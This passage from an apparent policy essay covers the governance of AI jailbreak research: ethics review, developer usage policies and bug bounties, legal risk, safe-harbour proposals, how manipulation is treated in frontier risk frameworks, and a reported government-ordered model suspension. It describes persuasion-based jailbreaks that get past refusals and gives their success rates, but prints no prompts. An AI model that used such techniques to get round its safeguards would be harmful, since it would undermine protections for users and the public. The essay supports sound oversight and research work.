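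Hantke and colleagues discuss two proposals that would make review happen earlier. Researchers could register their plans before starting, as they often do in medicine, or submit them to a board shared by several institutions. Either could cover dangerous studies of models as well as studies of people, and a board with technical members could tell a team to use a milder request or delete the model's answers after scoring them.

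The usual objection to review is that it slows down defensive work. Requiring approval before a study begins could cause real delays, especially for a team that wants to test a newly released model quickly. A shared board could reduce them by approving a general plan in advance, including the types of request a team may test, instead of each experiment separately. It would also have to let researchers who found a dangerous jailbreak by accident report it immediately. Conference review adds little delay, because researchers can report a weakness to the developer at any time, and NeurIPS fits its main ethics round into two weeks of a longer process.

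Finding reviewers may be harder. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult ethics committees about their ideas early on, but at least four senior ones said the committees didn't have the capacity. The community once had a service that answered authors' questions about ethics, but it closed because few people used it. The authors who most needed advice may not have known they had anything to ask.

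## What do AI developers and the law allow researchers to do?

A researcher who wants to persuade a commercial language model to answer requests it would normally refuse generally needs the developer's permission, even if the requests are trivial and the test couldn't hurt anyone. Developers mostly give that permission for work on the most serious subjects, such as biological weapons and hacking. The law rarely forbids the research, but it does little to protect researchers whose accounts a company closes.

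### Permission to test a commercial model

Anyone who uses a chatbot accepts its developer's usage policy, which usually forbids much more than the law does. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without defining either phrase. Using persuasion to get past a model's refusal very likely counts as circumvention, and the policy makes no exception for mild requests. A systematic test of a model's reluctance to insult people would still look like unsolicited safety testing, even if that reluctance is arguably a matter of manners and not a safeguard.

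The policy allows research and "model evaluation and benchmarking" with OpenAI's models, within its other restrictions. A team could therefore test a model's mathematical ability without asking for approval, but would probably need approval to measure how often flattery makes the model break a rule.

OpenAI grants exceptions case by case to "specific partners", after considering who they are, what they plan to do and which safeguards they will use. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. The policy's one example concerns national security and law enforcement, so an academic can't tell from it whether a jailbreak study could be approved.

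The same rules affect studies in which a model persuades people. OpenAI forbids using its services to manipulate or deceive anyone, or for political campaigning, and the policy doesn't mention participants who have consented. Read literally, the policy would require any team that repeated the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues on an OpenAI model to get an exception. An ethics board's approval would not be enough, because a board cannot waive a company's terms.

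Researchers could also face limits on how they use their results. OpenAI does not let people use its models' outputs, including labels, scores and outputs from evaluations, to train models intended as substitutes for its own. Suppose a team uses an OpenAI model to score thousands of jailbreak attempts and gives the scores to a small developer, which uses them to train its chatbot to refuse better. That may break the policy, even if the only purpose was to make the chatbot safer.

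Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits jailbreaking without its prior authorisation. Google's Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 forbids users to bypass safety filters, though Google may make exceptions for scientific or educational purposes. Google's wording is more favourable to researchers than Anthropic's, but they still can't know in advance whether Google will agree that a study qualifies.

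People who break OpenAI's rules may lose access or face other penalties, and can appeal. A study that sends the same objectionable request hundreds of times, as the Wharton follow-up did, probably looks like abuse to an automated monitor. If a company closed the account halfway through, the team might have results for some techniques and not others. Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can run them without an account. The rules therefore encourage cautious researchers to study open-weight models, whose weaknesses may differ from those of the products most people use.

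### Which attacks qualify for access or a reward?

Several developers pay outsiders to find weaknesses, but these bug-bounty programmes have concentrated on extreme cases. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, against their safeguards on biological and chemical weapons. Persuasion could qualify in principle, since what counted was whether the attack worked. But OpenAI's top prize required a single method to get answers to all ten of its test questions. If an appeal succeeded 51.3% of the time on each question, the overall rate in the Wharton follow-up, and the attempts were independent, the chance of getting all ten without a retry would be

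0.513^10 ≈ 0.13%,

or about 1 in 800. The real chance would presumably have been lower still, because developers guard these subjects more heavily than the ones the Wharton group tested.

Researchers can also work with developers directly. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, an Italian news report, OpenAI plans to let private and non-profit organisations evaluate its models during development and after release. They would examine four things:

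- the company's case that a model is safe to train or release
- its most important safeguards
- the model's capabilities in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement
- serious incidents in which a model has acted against its developers' intentions

The list of capabilities does not include persuasion, but an evaluator checking safeguards might well use it as a method of attack. OpenAI and the evaluator would have to agree on each request beforehand, and the evaluator would have to protect confidential information when publishing. These conditions suit an established testing organisation better than a doctoral student who wants to study flattery.

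OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered outside researchers free credits. Credits pay for queries and do not by themselves lift the usage policy.

Researchers who want to test ordinary refusals therefore tend to have no approved way to do so, because the usage policies forbid unapproved attacks and the bounties have paid for much more serious problems. A study like the Wharton pilot gives developers useful information about how their models respond to social pressure, but no obvious programme would have covered it.

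*Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a safety-research context can itself loosen refusals across all categories of harm. Developers therefore can't close the gap by having their models trust anyone who claims to be a researcher, and they have good reason to verify researchers outside the conversation. A company could check an applicant once and attach the permission to the account. It could also limit the permission to an agreed list of mild requests, which would make a mistaken approval much less dangerous.

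### Contracts, computer crime and safe harbour

Breaking a usage policy is usually a breach of contract, not a crime. The company could in principle sue, but it would have little damage to claim for if a team only got the model to produce a few insults.

Criminal law is less certain. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer who took money to look up a number plate in a police database had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. A researcher with an ordinary chatbot account is in a similar position, but the officer did not have to get past a safeguard, and a prosecutor might argue that answers blocked by a safeguard are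 off limits to every user.

In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work to find or fix a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. A chatbot's susceptibility to flattery may not count as a security flaw. The instruction does not prevent companies from suing, and it does not apply in other countries.

Some outputs are dangerous to obtain, even for research. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to a US national clearing house, so it could report a team that tests refusals on that subject.

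Longpre and colleagues (2024) made the best-known proposal for protecting researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to close their accounts. Researchers need both promises because they can't test a model without access to it, even if they are safe from lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues worried that AI companies would copy social media companies, which could avoid bad headlines and lawsuits by limiting what outsiders could study.

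Malicious users would also claim to be researchers, but a safe harbour with conditions can deal with much of this problem. Somebody who sells a working attack or uses an answer to hurt people has not acted in good faith and would lose the protection. Withdrawing protection afterwards is too late if the answer was dangerous enough, so it makes sense to protect requests broadly when they could do little harm and require approval when they could do serious harm.

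By late 2026, developers had adopted only parts of the idea, such as Anthropic's open reporting programme for hacking jailbreaks. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, goes further in one respect. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and the code limits how long a company can delay publication. But this protects only evaluators whom the company has admitted under its own published criteria. OpenAI has signed the code and still forbids unsolicited testing, which is compatible with the code because companies don't have to admit every evaluator.

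### Does manipulation count as a severe risk?

OpenAI and Google each publish a framework listing the capabilities they consider most dangerous and what they will do before releasing a model that has them. The lists also influence outside research, since OpenAI's planned capability evaluations cover exactly the categories in its framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, and Google added harmful manipulation to its own that September.

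Persuasion had been one of the categories OpenAI tested for, and its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests can follow how close models are to causing it.
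3. *Severe*: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. *Net new*: people could not do the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could prevent it.

OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit the criteria but doesn't go through them one by one. Severity is an obvious problem, because a propaganda campaign could swing an election without killing anyone or costing a measurable sum. The fifth criterion is probably even harder to meet, because opinions change gradually and other people have time to argue back.

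This is a reasonable case for not tracking persuasion alongside biological weapons, but a weaker one for dropping it altogether. The framework also lists research categories for capabilities that do not yet meet the criteria but might contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to that list and left persuasion off it. Another research category, long-range autonomy, still covers part of persuasion because it includes a model's ability to trick people when an attack requires it.

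OpenAI says it now handles persuasion through its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, its investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where digital content came from. These measures may do more against everyday propaganda than a tracked risk category would, but none of them automatically holds up a model's release until the company has adequate safeguards, as a tracked category can. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts criticised the removal of persuasion, while others praised the framework's clearer risk categories.

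In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* explains that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully follow the new document.

OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* applied it to the company's Astra model. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had promised to revise the framework for reasons that concerned hacking and the safety of its own training systems. It did not mention persuasion.

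Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 (Google, 2026), published in April, keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

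Google does not say how large a change must be to count as substantial, and laboratory results alone could hardly determine that. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 points in experiments by Costello and colleagues. That is a big effect for one conversation, but it doesn't show that anybody would act on the belief, or that those actions would together cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's own participant studies at least measure behaviour as well as opinion.

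Google also uses two baselines for this threshold. It defines the added harm relative to a world without generative AI, which keeps the standard fixed as models improve. But when deciding whether to release a model that has reached the threshold, it may consider whether competitors already offer something similar with weaker safeguards. That second comparison is open to GovAI's "boiling frog" objection.

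Google recommends fairly modest protection against theft of a model that reaches the threshold, arguing that manipulation does its damage slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI dropped persuasion for much the same reasons. The companies seem to disagree more about whether a slow harm belongs in a framework for severe risks than about how manipulation works. Google's approach seems better because a company that keeps measuring a slow harm may notice when the harm speeds up.

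Google's framework also lists bug bounties, user verification and jailbreak fixes among the safeguards the company might use once a model reaches the threshold. Inviting jailbreak reports before then would be sensible, since Google DeepMind does not currently accept them through its security programme.

### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act bans the manipulative techniques described earlier. It also bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Both bans protect people, so they do not stop a researcher from manipulating a chatbot.

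The EU AI Act has two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Many persuasion studies would not clearly qualify for either exemption. If Costello and colleagues had worked in the EU, they could have argued that their retrained version of GPT-4o existed only for research, but the standard GPT-4o was already a commercial product that OpenAI had developed for other purposes. A study would seldom need an exemption, however, because the ban applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely, and an ethics board should not approve such an experiment anyway. The exemptions also do not replace consent or data-protection law.

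The European code of practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess their most advanced models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. OpenAI did so a few months after removing manipulation from its own framework.

### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, a report of a jailbreak apparently led to the withdrawal of two commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived, including its own employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers.

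The government issued the order under its power to control exports. Earlier controls had mostly covered chips and computing equipment, according to Inquirer's *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Such checks would seriously hinder research, because international teams are common in this field and an order limited to foreigners could leave some members unable to repeat their colleagues' experiments.

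Anthropic's account of the reasons is one-sided, and the company had a lot to lose. It said the government's letter gave no details, but that officials seemed to believe someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

Knowledge at Wharton presented the Wharton group's research as timely because of this order. But Anthropic described a narrow technique involving a routine coding task, and nothing in the company's statement suggests that the technique relied on flattery, authority or any other social pressure. The suspension shows what governments may do about jailbreaks, but it is not evidence that persuasion was to blame.

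Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak was not universal. The company, the US and British governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal one. Anthropic thinks that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to keep them narrow or expensive and to detect them quickly. To do this, it keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days. If a research team deletes dangerous answers after scoring them, the company will therefore still have copies until the 30 days are over. Participants in a persuasion study should know that the company keeps their conversations for the same period.

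Most persuasion-based attacks fall between universal and narrow, because they work on a range of requests but often fail. If any repeatable jailbreak justified a suspension, the Wharton follow-up would have justified withdrawing all three models it tested. Anthropic warned that such a standard would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers, which seems right.

Harsh and unpredictable consequences could also discourage disclosure. A company that might lose a product over a minor finding has a reason to test less, give fewer outsiders access and require secrecy from those it does admit. Researchers might keep quiet to avoid a dispute with a company whose models they need for their next study. A competitor would have a strong motive to describe a small flaw to officials in the most alarming terms.

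The threat of suspension could also help by making companies read researchers' reports more carefully. Mindgard's report to Anthropic that spring got an automatic reply about a banned account. But the threat works best if companies can tell which weaknesses would lead to suspension. A regulator could publish a standard based on a jailbreak's marginal risk, give the developer a short time to respond, and suspend a model immediately only when the danger is grave.

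Anthropic says it supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a law would also be a good place to put a safe harbour for researchers. Companies have been slow to promise one voluntarily, and a government that acts on jailbreak reports has its own reasons to want researchers to keep reporting.
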